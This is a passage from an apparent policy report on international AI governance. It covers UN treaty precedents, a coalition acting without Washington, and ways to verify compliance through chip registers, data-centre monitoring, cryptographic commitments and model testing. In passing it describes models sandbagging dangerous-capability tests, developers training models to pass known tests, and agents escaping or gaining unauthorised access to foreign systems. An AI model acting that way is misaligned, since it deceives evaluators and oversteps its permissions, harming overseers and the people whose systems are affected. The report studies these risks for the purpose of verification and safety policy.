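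The International Criminal Court is the clearest warning of how the United States might treat a regime it opposes. The United States voted against the court's founding treaty in 1998, mainly because the court could prosecute Americans for crimes committed on a member's territory even if their country never joined. Clinton signed the treaty in 2000 to keep some influence over the court, but the Bush administration renounced the signature in 2002. That year, Congress authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans whom the court detained. Trump imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020, and Biden lifted them. Trump imposed new ones in 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The United States has been more supportive when the court pursued other people, and voted in 2011 to refer Libya to it. An AI regime that tried to prosecute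 American executives for conduct in California could face similar treatment.

People who want trade penalties usually cite the Montreal Protocol. Its parties banned imports of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. These bans gave countries that depended on trade a reason to join, and probably influenced South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and refrigerators, which joined in 1992. However, they did not bring in the United States, which had helped to write them. It ratified the protocol in 1988, after government analysts estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the controls cost. It had also banned most aerosols using these chemicals a decade earlier and wanted foreign competitors to face similar limits. Support from American industry also helped secure ratification.

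The protocol also started from a much stronger position than an AI coalition would have. It could not take effect until its parties accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. A coalition without the United States and China would have a far smaller share of the world's AI computing power.

Under the protocol, however, the parties could exempt a non-party from the trade limits if they found that it was following the rules and it supplied the necessary data. A similar clause would suit an AI treaty that kept a seat open for Washington. It could let American companies sell freely if they met the treaty's standards, without requiring the president to sign anything he considered "globalist".

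### A deep agreement or a broad one

In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. By this standard, a treaty may have achieved nothing even if every member obeys it.

Membership also matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the danger from frontier models were proportional to computing power. If every country except the United States and China eliminated the danger from its own machines, the world total would fall by only their combined share, about 10 per cent. A rule that made every country's models 15 per cent safer would reduce it more. The coalition could reduce the danger by more than its own share, because its rules can also change American models sold in its markets. But danger is not really proportional to computing power, and one escaped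 agent could do more harm than many well-run data centres.

A small group can agree on stricter terms because it need not satisfy its most reluctant member. In later work, the same three political scientists found that cooperation can deepen if the most committed states begin alone and admit others gradually. This supports starting without Washington, provided the founders do not weaken the rules for each new member. It is weaker support for a full ban on advanced training, because the founders would give up the benefits of that training while their rivals carried on.

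The coalition could set different terms for different tasks. Any country, even one that refused inspections, could join a system for sharing incident reports. A smaller group of countries could require tests before a model entered their markets. The United States could then join with few obligations, although it might use the incident reports and never accept the tests.

### Evidence that it reduces risk

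American companies' behaviour at home would be much better evidence of whether the regime worked than the number of signatures. Evaluators could check whether a developer fixed a serious flaw found by a foreign test, both in the version that Americans use and in the copies running inside its own laboratory. They could also measure how long skilled attackers need to defeat a model's safeguards, before and after the rules take effect, and compare models sold in the coalition's markets with those that are not. If only the models sold in those markets improved, that would suggest the rules had helped, though companies that sell abroad may also be more careful to begin with.

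The delay between an incident and a warning to its victims would be a more useful measure than the number of incidents, because better reporting would raise that number at first. An American company whose agent broke into a foreign government's systems should tell that government within days, even if Washington had no legal duty to do so.

Finally, the coalition would have to enforce its rules against a popular American product while the United States threatened tariffs. If members granted exemptions, or if developers sold them older models and kept the most capable ones for use at home, the regime might still protect members from some misuse but would do little about the danger from American laboratories.

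## Whether a text agreed by rival powers can carry a UN regime

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first drafts of the treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and limit how many countries have them. Other governments then negotiated changes, and most of them eventually joined. Supporters of a UN regime for advanced AI can cite this history when they ask Washington and Beijing to put forward a draft resolution or treaty together. A joint text would face no American or Chinese veto, and an American president would find it harder to dismiss as a "globalist scheme".

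Six cases since 1963 suggest that an agreement between rival powers can be the basis for UN rules, mainly when the subject is narrow and the powers have already settled their main differences. But such an agreement does not guarantee that the United States will stay in. The United States has twice left the Paris Agreement on climate change, which it did much to create. Rules that depend on two powers are also hard to enforce once those powers fall out.

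### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In September 1962 the American deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no plans to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that his government was ready to agree on a ban, and President Kennedy supported the idea the next day. On 17 October 1963 the Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation. It welcomed the two governments' stated intentions and called on all states to keep such weapons out of orbit.

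The United States accepted the resolution although it provided for no inspections. American officials thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit well enough. The United States also gave up little by agreeing, because missiles on the ground were more accurate than orbiting bombs would have been and easier to maintain.

The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty in June 1966. The Assembly endorsed the resulting Outer Space Treaty that December, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none in April 1967. Article IV made their 1963 promise not to place nuclear weapons in orbit legally binding. The treaty also gave other states the right to explore space freely and required countries to pay for damage caused by objects they launch.

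No country is publicly known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. But the treaty left a loophole. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested missiles designed to fly part of an orbit before dropping their warheads, and the American government concluded that this was legal. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Russia then vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution in the Security Council that would have reaffirmed the ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. The General Assembly reaffirmed the ban that December by 167 votes to 4, with Russia voting against and China abstaining, according to the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

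### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union had to settle a dispute about Germany before they could agree on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Moscow would not accept a text that let West Germany share control of American nuclear weapons, and Washington dropped its plans for a joint NATO nuclear force only in the mid-1960s. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they still disagreed about it.

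The drafts required most countries to give up nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. Countries without the weapons wanted something in return, and over the next ten months they obtained:

- stronger rights to civil nuclear technology, with a duty on advanced countries to help others develop it;
- a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament;
- regular opportunities to review the treaty, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one;
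- a declaration by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which the Security Council welcomed, that they would seek immediate help for any member threatened with nuclear attack.

The Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty has about 190 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s.

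The nuclear powers have been slower to deliver their side of the bargain. A conference to review the treaty ended in May 2026 without consensus. In October, 150 states voted in an Assembly committee to call again on the nuclear powers to "fully implement their obligations" on disarmament, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). China and Russia voted against the text, and the United States abstained. States without nuclear weapons still lack a universal, legally binding guarantee against nuclear attack. They asked for one again that autumn in a text that passed 122 to none, according to Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*.

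Many governments would remember this bargain if the United States and China proposed a similar one on AI. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that developing countries' early suspicion of AI safety was partly a fear of another non-proliferation regime. A text that let two countries keep the most capable models and denied them to everyone else would confirm that fear. Other states would ask for something in return, as they did in 1968, and would probably insist on chips, computing time or money instead of another promise.

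### Syria's chemical weapons

After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria, an ally of Russia. On 14 September, US Secretary of State John Kerry and Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014. Thirteen days later, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which made the removal binding. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the worldwide ban, reached Damascus in early October.

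Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014 but kept part of its programme. The UN reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, but that in September 2024 its director-general still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

The agreement between the United States and Russia that created the regime for Syria's chemical weapons did not last long enough for the regime to be enforced. Resolution 2118 envisaged sanctions or force if Syria disobeyed, but only through a further resolution, which Russia could veto. In October 2017 investigators appointed by the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin that April in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, and they had to stop work.

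Kerry and Lavrov also had an easier task than American and Chinese negotiators would have on AI, because the duties fell on Syria rather than on their own countries. Similarly, the United States and China might find it easier to agree on rules against criminals who use AI than on rules for their own laboratories.

### Paris and Kigali

The United States and China have twice helped to create global environmental rules by first agreeing with each other. In November 2014, Presidents Obama and Xi announced national climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two presidents also agreed that countries' responsibilities should differ "in light of different national circumstances". This phrase softened an old division between rich countries,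 which had to cut emissions, and developing ones, which did not. Negotiators included the phrase in the Paris Agreement of December 2015.

Under the Paris Agreement, every party must set a target and report on its progress, but no party has a legal duty to reach its target. This design let President Obama join without seeking the Senate's consent. Poorer countries gained a commitment to continued climate finance, and small island states gained a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement survived because nearly every other country stayed, including China, its other main sponsor. A joint text on AI would have to keep the United States in, which the Paris Agreement did not do.

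The second case concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers adopted them to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing limits under the Montreal Protocol since 2010, and China had resisted. In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed in California to work together to reduce HFCs through the protocol. The two countries never submitted a joint draft, but China's change of position removed one of the main obstacles. In October 2016 the protocol's parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut their use of HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent over about three decades.

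Developing countries got easier terms at Kigali. Rich countries had to start cutting their use in 2019, while China and most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024. India and some other hot countries have until 2028. The protocol's existing fund helps pay for the change.

The US Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds it needed. American manufacturers wanted it because they made the replacement chemicals and equipment, and because parties will have to restrict trade in HFCs with non-parties from 2033. A 2020 law signed by President Trump already required nearly the same cuts at home. Even so, senators voted 96 to 0 to add a demand that the protocol stop treating China as a developing country.

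The amendment's weakness is that countries report their own production. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues found from atmospheric measurements that emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, had reached a record high, even though China and India had reported measures that should have almost eliminated them. Scientists could detect the discrepancy because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, but a secret training run would leave no such trace.

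### The cyber resolution of 2021

In 2018, Russia and the United States sponsored competing resolutions on computer security, so the UN had to run two groups on the subject at once. Both groups agreed on reports in the spring of 2021. That autumn, the two countries proposed a single draft resolution that welcomed both reports and supported one new working group for all members. More than 100 states co-sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December.

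Russia invaded Ukraine less than three months later, and by autumn 2022 UN members were again voting on competing cyber texts. The working group still met until July 2025. It set up a global directory of officials governments can contact during a cyber incident, much like what the United States and China are planning for AI. According to an automatic transcript published by the UN, its members also agreed to keep developing a checklist for applying norms of behaviour that are explicitly voluntary and non-binding.

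The working group survived the collapse in relations because it demanded so little of governments, which could exchange phone numbers and still attack each other's networks. Its permanent successor is already under strain. In October 2026 Russia introduced a draft favouring a binding treaty based on national sovereignty, and Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the new forum from outside, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

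### The two AI resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus its first resolution on AI, as China News Service's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* reported. The United States led the drafting, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The text encourages "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. On 1 July the Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

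So each power had already backed the other's text, and neither had to do anything as a result. Part of the reason is that both texts are non-binding recommendations. Resolution 1884 was also a recommendation, but it contained a clear promise about a single act, which diplomats could copy into a treaty three years later. The AI resolutions contain no such promise. The strongest paragraph in the American text calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights, and each government can decide which systems those are. Neither text sets a deadline or a capability threshold, and both exclude military AI.

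Co-sponsorship therefore required little of either power. The United States co-sponsored China's text, which advocates an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, but tightened its controls on chip exports to China that December. China co-sponsored the American text, endorsing human rights throughout the life of AI systems, and kept its censorship rules. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's standard, the two resolutions had almost no depth between the two powers. They did help make AI a normal subject for the Assembly, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue the next year.

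American support did not last either. In February 2026, AP (2026) reported the United States "strongly objecting" to the Panel. The United States has also changed its position on a UN text outside AI. On 29 October 2026, 178 states voted for a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, and only the United States voted against it. The Assembly had adopted that resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). American support for a UN text in one year is therefore weak evidence of how the United States will vote in the next.

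### What the successes share

| Case | Subject | What the powers had settled first | How others could check | What other states gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Neither planned to put them there | Tracking of launches and satellites | Free access to space, payment for damage |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | No sharing of control with allies | Inspectors in non-nuclear states | Civil technology, promises of disarmament |
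| Syria | One country's chemical weapons | A timetable for removal | Inspectors in Syria | Syria avoided American bombing |
| Paris Agreement | Emissions from whole economies | Each country sets its own target | National reports | Climate finance |
| Kigali Amendment | One family of gases | Use of an existing treaty | National reports, air samples | Money and later deadlines |
| Cyber resolution | Conduct of states online | One forum instead of two | Little to check | A seat and training for every state |

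Paris is the only treaty in the table that covers whole economies and the only one that the United States has left. These facts are probably connected, because emissions rules affect oil, cars, electricity and farming, and so create many domestic opponents. Kigali's rules on HFCs affected a few industries that largely supported them. A treaty on AI in general would resemble Paris, while a duty to warn other states about an escaped agent would be more like Kigali.

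In each case the powers agreed before they went to the UN, which then brought in the other states and, where the rules required them, inspectors. No major power gave up anything it badly wanted under these texts. American and Soviet leaders kept their missiles, and Kerry kept the threat of force. MIRI's proposed limits on training would require the United States and China to give up something they badly want, since many of their leaders regard more capable AI as essential to their countries' power.

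These six cases make joint texts look more reliable than they are, because all six produced a result. In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The subject was narrow and neither side wanted the weapons. But other states thought the ban pointless unless it also covered attacks on nuclear power stations. The talks stalled, and there is still no treaty. A US–China text on AI that offered other governments nothing could fail the same way, even if both sponsors were sincere.

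### From Shenzhen to a treaty: a worked example

Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Before it could become a UN text, their officials would have to write it down and settle what it covers. Of the two accounts quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), only the American one mentions military decisions.

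The draft might contain two sentences: "Only a human being may decide to use a nuclear weapon. A human being must authorise every major military operation that uses AI." The first would be fairly easy to agree on, since Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in 2024. The second needs a definition of "major" and a rule for the many smaller decisions that follow an authorisation. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that as AI spreads into early warning and reconnaissance, it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (Boston 25 News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*). His institute has a new centre on military AI, partly funded by all five recognised nuclear powers, where American and Chinese experts could work on definitions without committing their governments.

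China and the United States would also disagree over the draft's introduction. In September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", CNews reported. His government would probably want a line about access to technology. American diplomats would resist that, as well as any suggestion that military AI is mainly a danger. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) told the Assembly that AI would reduce unintentional harm in war and increase confidence in arms control agreements.

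The sponsors would then take the draft to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and meets each October. The Panel and the Dialogue could not consider it because both are limited to non-military AI. In October 2026, weeks before Shenzhen, the United States told the First Committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik. The United States would have to reverse this position before it could introduce the text.

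They would also be reversing their recent votes. In November 2024 the committee approved a Dutch and South Korean text on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it voted against a similar text, according to Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In explaining its vote, the United States warned of a regime with "centralised control over a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters", as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. A joint text would be easier to defend at home if it left each country in control of its own forces.

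Other governments would try to strengthen the draft in committee. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insist on human control of weapons, and Pakistan complained in October that armed forces were already using AI to identify targets. They could propose extending the draft's second sentence from major operations to every attack. Any state can ask for separate votes on parts of a text. When the committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, it voted separately on 11 provisions, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia voted against that resolution and China abstained. If an amendment went further than the two sponsors would accept, they could withdraw their draft, or keep it and vote against the amended part.

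The final vote in the Assembly would be the easiest step. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a text demanding that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Britain, Russia and France voted against it and 44 states abstained, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China did not vote against it. Several abstainers were allies that rely on American nuclear protection, and many of them would probably support a text that Washington had helped to write.

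The American vote may be consistent with the Lima statement, because the Assembly's demand was broader and covered whole command and communications systems. A joint text limited to the decision to use a nuclear weapon could therefore win American support where the 2025 text did not. Russia would be the most likely opponent. Its UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, 72news.ru reports, but Russia has only one vote in the Assembly.

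Even if a huge majority voted for the draft, it would be only a recommendation. If it covered only nuclear weapons, it would commit the United States and China to something they had already affirmed, but in a single published text witnessed by most of the world. That would be a modest gain, and it could come fairly quickly, perhaps in December 2027, if both governments wanted it.

### The treaty step

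The obvious place to negotiate binding rules on military AI is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The convention does not cover nuclear weapons, so it would suit only the second sentence of the draft. In September 2026 its parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

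At the November conference, a clear majority of the parties supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the following days. By Thursday evening, delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone present could explain, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force open.

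Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Washington wanted non-binding guidelines, drafted over five years. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that it could disappoint people.

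A joint American and Chinese proposal would remove one major opponent from these talks, but Russia could still block it. The sponsors would do better to leave the convention. They could ask the Assembly to call a separate conference that decides by vote. They would find many supporters in the Assembly, where 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in autumn 2026, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Or they could sign a treaty with each other and open it to all other states, which would let them control the wording.

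A treaty on military AI would have to add something to existing law. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) already affirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Requiring a person to authorise each major operation would go further, but armed forces could comply by having an officer approve everything. A stricter duty, such as a minimum review time, would slow down weapons that the American and Chinese militaries both want to speed up. The treaty would also need American ratification, and senators would ask how they could know that China was obeying it. Negotiators could probably finish a treaty on nuclear decisions within a few years, as they did for space. A treaty on major operations looks unlikely while commanders see speed as an advantage.

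### The Assembly or the Security Council

The Security Council could skip several of these steps. It made the plan for Syria binding in 13 days, while more than three years passed between the Assembly's resolution on weapons in orbit and the signing of the Outer Space Treaty. A Council decision also binds states that voted against it or took no part in it.

The Council's drawback is that the text must satisfy Russia, Britain and France as well as the two sponsors. Britain and France would probably accept human control of nuclear decisions, because both declared it their policy in 2022, along with the United States. Russia is again the obstacle. In April 2024 it vetoed the American and Japanese draft on nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Assembly passed a text on the same subject eight months later. If Russia opposed a joint text, Beijing and Washington would therefore have to take it to the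 Assembly, even if they preferred the Council.

The United States and China could also use their vetoes to protect their own forces. If a Council resolution required human control and the American army violated the resolution, the United States could veto any penalty, just as Russia used its veto to protect Syria. This might appeal to a president who worries about sovereignty, but other governments would see a rule that the Council could enforce only against them.

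The Council is better suited to rules about people outside government. The United States, China and Russia joined a unanimous vote in 2004 for Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to criminalize using AI to build biological weapons or attack hospitals, and to warn other governments when it learns of such a plan. The permanent members would lose little. Some governments complained in 2004 that 15 states were legislating for everyone else, and they would have a stronger case if a US–China text obliged them to police AI without giving them the necessary testing tools and expertise.

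## Whether compliance can be checked at a price Washington would accept

The Senate would be unlikely to approve limits on AI without evidence that China was obeying them, and nobody can provide that evidence now. Governments can estimate how much computing power a rival has, but they cannot reliably tell what the rival is using it for, and most of the tools they might use to find out are still proposals. The United States has let international inspectors into civil nuclear sites and chemical plants, but kept the right to turn them away from anything important to national security. If China had the same right, inspectors might never see the sites that worried Washington most.

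### Why Washington would want proof

States often refuse to limit themselves unless their rivals accept the same limits, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out. An unverified promise would be especially risky for the United States, which could lose its lead before it noticed that a Chinese laboratory was cheating.

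Washington might object even to a freeze that China obeyed, because China could use the time to catch up. Political scientists call this a concern about relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with a rival. Verification cannot remove this concern, because it can only show that China is not catching up by breaking the rules.

Inspection could also expose secrets that help a rival catch up. A frontier data centre holds model weights, training code, customers' data and sometimes military work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme suitable for data on road traffic might be impractical for state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola. Giving both countries equal access would hurt the leader more, because its secrets are worth more to the follower than the follower's are to it.

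Some agreements avoid most of this difficulty. Harack and colleagues think agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, or to pool resources for a common project, can be verified today. They think rules on what data centres compute can't be verified yet, but expect these rules could be after five years of serious effort. They are most pessimistic about AI-enabled weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years. If they are right, the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen would be hard to verify.

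### When cheating pays

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected, loses L if inspectors catch it, and faces a chance p of being caught. Its average gain from cheating is (1 − p) × G − p × L, which is positive whenever p is below G/(G + L). To remove the incentive to cheat, the checks would need to make the chance of detection at least G/(G + L).

If a state would gain 10 from undetected cheating (G) and lose 5 if caught (L), inspectors need a 67 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. If L rises to 20, they need only 33 per cent. Heavier penalties can make up for weaker inspections, which should appeal to a government worried about its secrets. But the penalties have to be credible. If only the Security Council could punish a breach, the United States and China could each veto their own punishment. L would then be close to zero for them, and inspectors would have to catch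 nearly every violation.

Repeated inspections make a secret training run more likely to be found. Suppose that each monthly inspection has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the run. Five inspections would have a 67 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.8⁵). A run that finished in three months would face only a 49 per cent chance of discovery. That would deter a government that stood to lose 20 but not one that stood to lose 5.

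The basic formula leaves out time, which matters even more than this suggests. A state that gains a decisive lead by cheating before anyone finds out may be too strong to punish, and its gain would be far larger. If the gain (G) were 1,000 and the loss if caught (L) were 20, inspectors would need a 98 per cent chance of detecting the cheating. The IAEA plans for this problem in nuclear inspections by aiming to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium within about a month if the metal is in a form that a state could quickly turn into a weapon. Nobody knows the equivalent period for AI. Training a frontier model takes months, but a stolen model can be used immediately.

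The formula also leaves out false alarms. If an automated check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest data centres, checking 1,000 of them would produce about ten false accusations. The formula treats a country as a single decision-maker, although a company might cheat without its government's knowledge. It also assumes that cheating is attractive. If Chinese and American leaders both came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, G would be negative and neither would want to cheat. Few of their public statements suggest they believe this.

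### Counting chips and finding data centres

Most proposals start with chips, because chips are physical and developers need large numbers of them to train frontier models. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the nuclear agency's tools one by one for possible lessons. A register of chips would resemble the IAEA's accounts of uranium and plutonium. The comparison does not extend to finished models, since a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

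Manufacturers already keep sales records, and the United States licenses exports of advanced chips, but there is no international chip register. Such a register could list each chip's owner and location, but it would miss smuggled chips and any that a government made in secret. Gaming processors are another gap, since the most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. A register would also show countries the amount and location of each other's computing power, which would be useful to military planners.

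*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the rest of verification into two tasks: accounting for what known data centres do, and making sure that nobody is hiding data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. Satellites, electricity records and spies can help with the second task without the other country's consent.

How easily a data centre can be hidden depends on what the treaty forbids. In training, an Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. With cooling, they would draw roughly 1.5 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Training a model like GPT-4 in a month would take about 20,000 chips and 30 megawatts, which is much harder to conceal. The strictest limits are therefore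 the hardest to check from outside. This is also why MIRI would monitor anyone with more than 16 H100s. A group of 16 would need about five years to reach the limit, but a treaty that ignored groups of 1,000 would be easy to evade.

Compliance could be even harder to check if chips are scattered. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train one model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

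At a declared data centre, inspectors could watch the fence and check everything that passes through the gates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, because most sites already have fences and cameras. Inspectors might also install their own cameras inside to make sure nobody adds, removes or alters chips. These methods would expose fairly little beyond the site's layout and equipment, but they would not show whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

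### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Devices outside the chips could provide some of the missing information. Power meters would show how hard the chips were working, and taps on the network cables could record the data passing between them. Inspectors could then compare the developer's declared work with the total estimated from the meter readings. A large gap would suggest that the declaration was incomplete. This comparison is harder in a data centre that mixes old and new chips, because they use different amounts of electricity for the same work.

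A reading of all the network traffic would reveal almost everything about a model. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a way for inspectors to learn whether a training run was legal without seeing the model itself:

- While the chips are working, they or the network devices produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
- Later, the developer sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
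- Computers there check that the data match the commitment, so the developer cannot substitute an innocent training run for a forbidden one.
- The computers apply the treaty's rules to the real data. Only the result leaves the building.

Parts of this system exist. Some leading AI chips offer "confidential computing", which lets someone run a calculation on data without being able to read it. The neutral data centre and the network devices that could make the commitments at scale are still proposals. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. They expect new features built into the chips to take years and to need help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. They also see no practical way to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden functions, because a complete examination would destroy it. China would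 have good reason to worry about this if the chips were American. Devices outside the chips could be made with older manufacturing methods, which the two countries could check or carry out together.

In theory, this approach would reveal only whether a country had complied, but a single security flaw could expose the world's most valuable models, and it would miss undeclared chips. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing secrets. He may well be right about the technology, but a president would have to trust that American model weights were safe in a building that Chinese engineers had helped design.

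The five-year estimate is a problem because, at the pace reported by the Scientific Panel, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle would double nine to fifteen times in that period. Harack and colleagues also say the tools will not appear without political will.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require a country to switch off its chips if the treaty's technical body could not get enough assurance about how the country was using them. Inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off, which they could do with existing methods while better verification tools are being developed. But a shutdown would be ruinous for American cloud companies, so better verification would greatly reduce the cost of any limit on training.

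### Testing models

A treaty could require developers either to run agreed versions of the tests they already use for dangerous abilities or to let foreign evaluators run their own tests.

A good test result can be misleading, because the developer might present a safer model than the one it uses, or train the model to pass tests whose contents it knows. A model can also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep part of their tests secret for this reason. Secrecy also protects classified information, which good questions about nerve agents or cyberattacks may contain. But a developer would be reluctant to run secret foreign code on its best model. The neutral data centre could help here too, by running one country's tests on another's model without either country seeing the other's data.

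Checking that a developer has followed a testing procedure is easier than proving its model is safe. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the Scientific Panel, includes these checks in its definition of verification. American companies may accept such checks, because the White House Accord already includes a promise of outside audits of their controls.

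### Incident reports

Incident reports are the least intrusive item on the list. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a report would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

Victims provide a partial check on whether a country is reporting honestly, but China would have no such check on an accident that stayed inside an American laboratory. A report can also reveal weaknesses that the recipient could exploit. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information.

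### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed much more intrusive inspection than it would probably accept for AI. On 14 June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. Baruch (1946) argued in *The Baruch Plan* that this would make inspection easier, because inspectors who found anyone other than the authority running a dangerous plant would know it was illegal without having to determine its purpose.

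Baruch's plan built on an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted punishment for violations to be certain, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto it. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared secretly, so there would be little time for debate.

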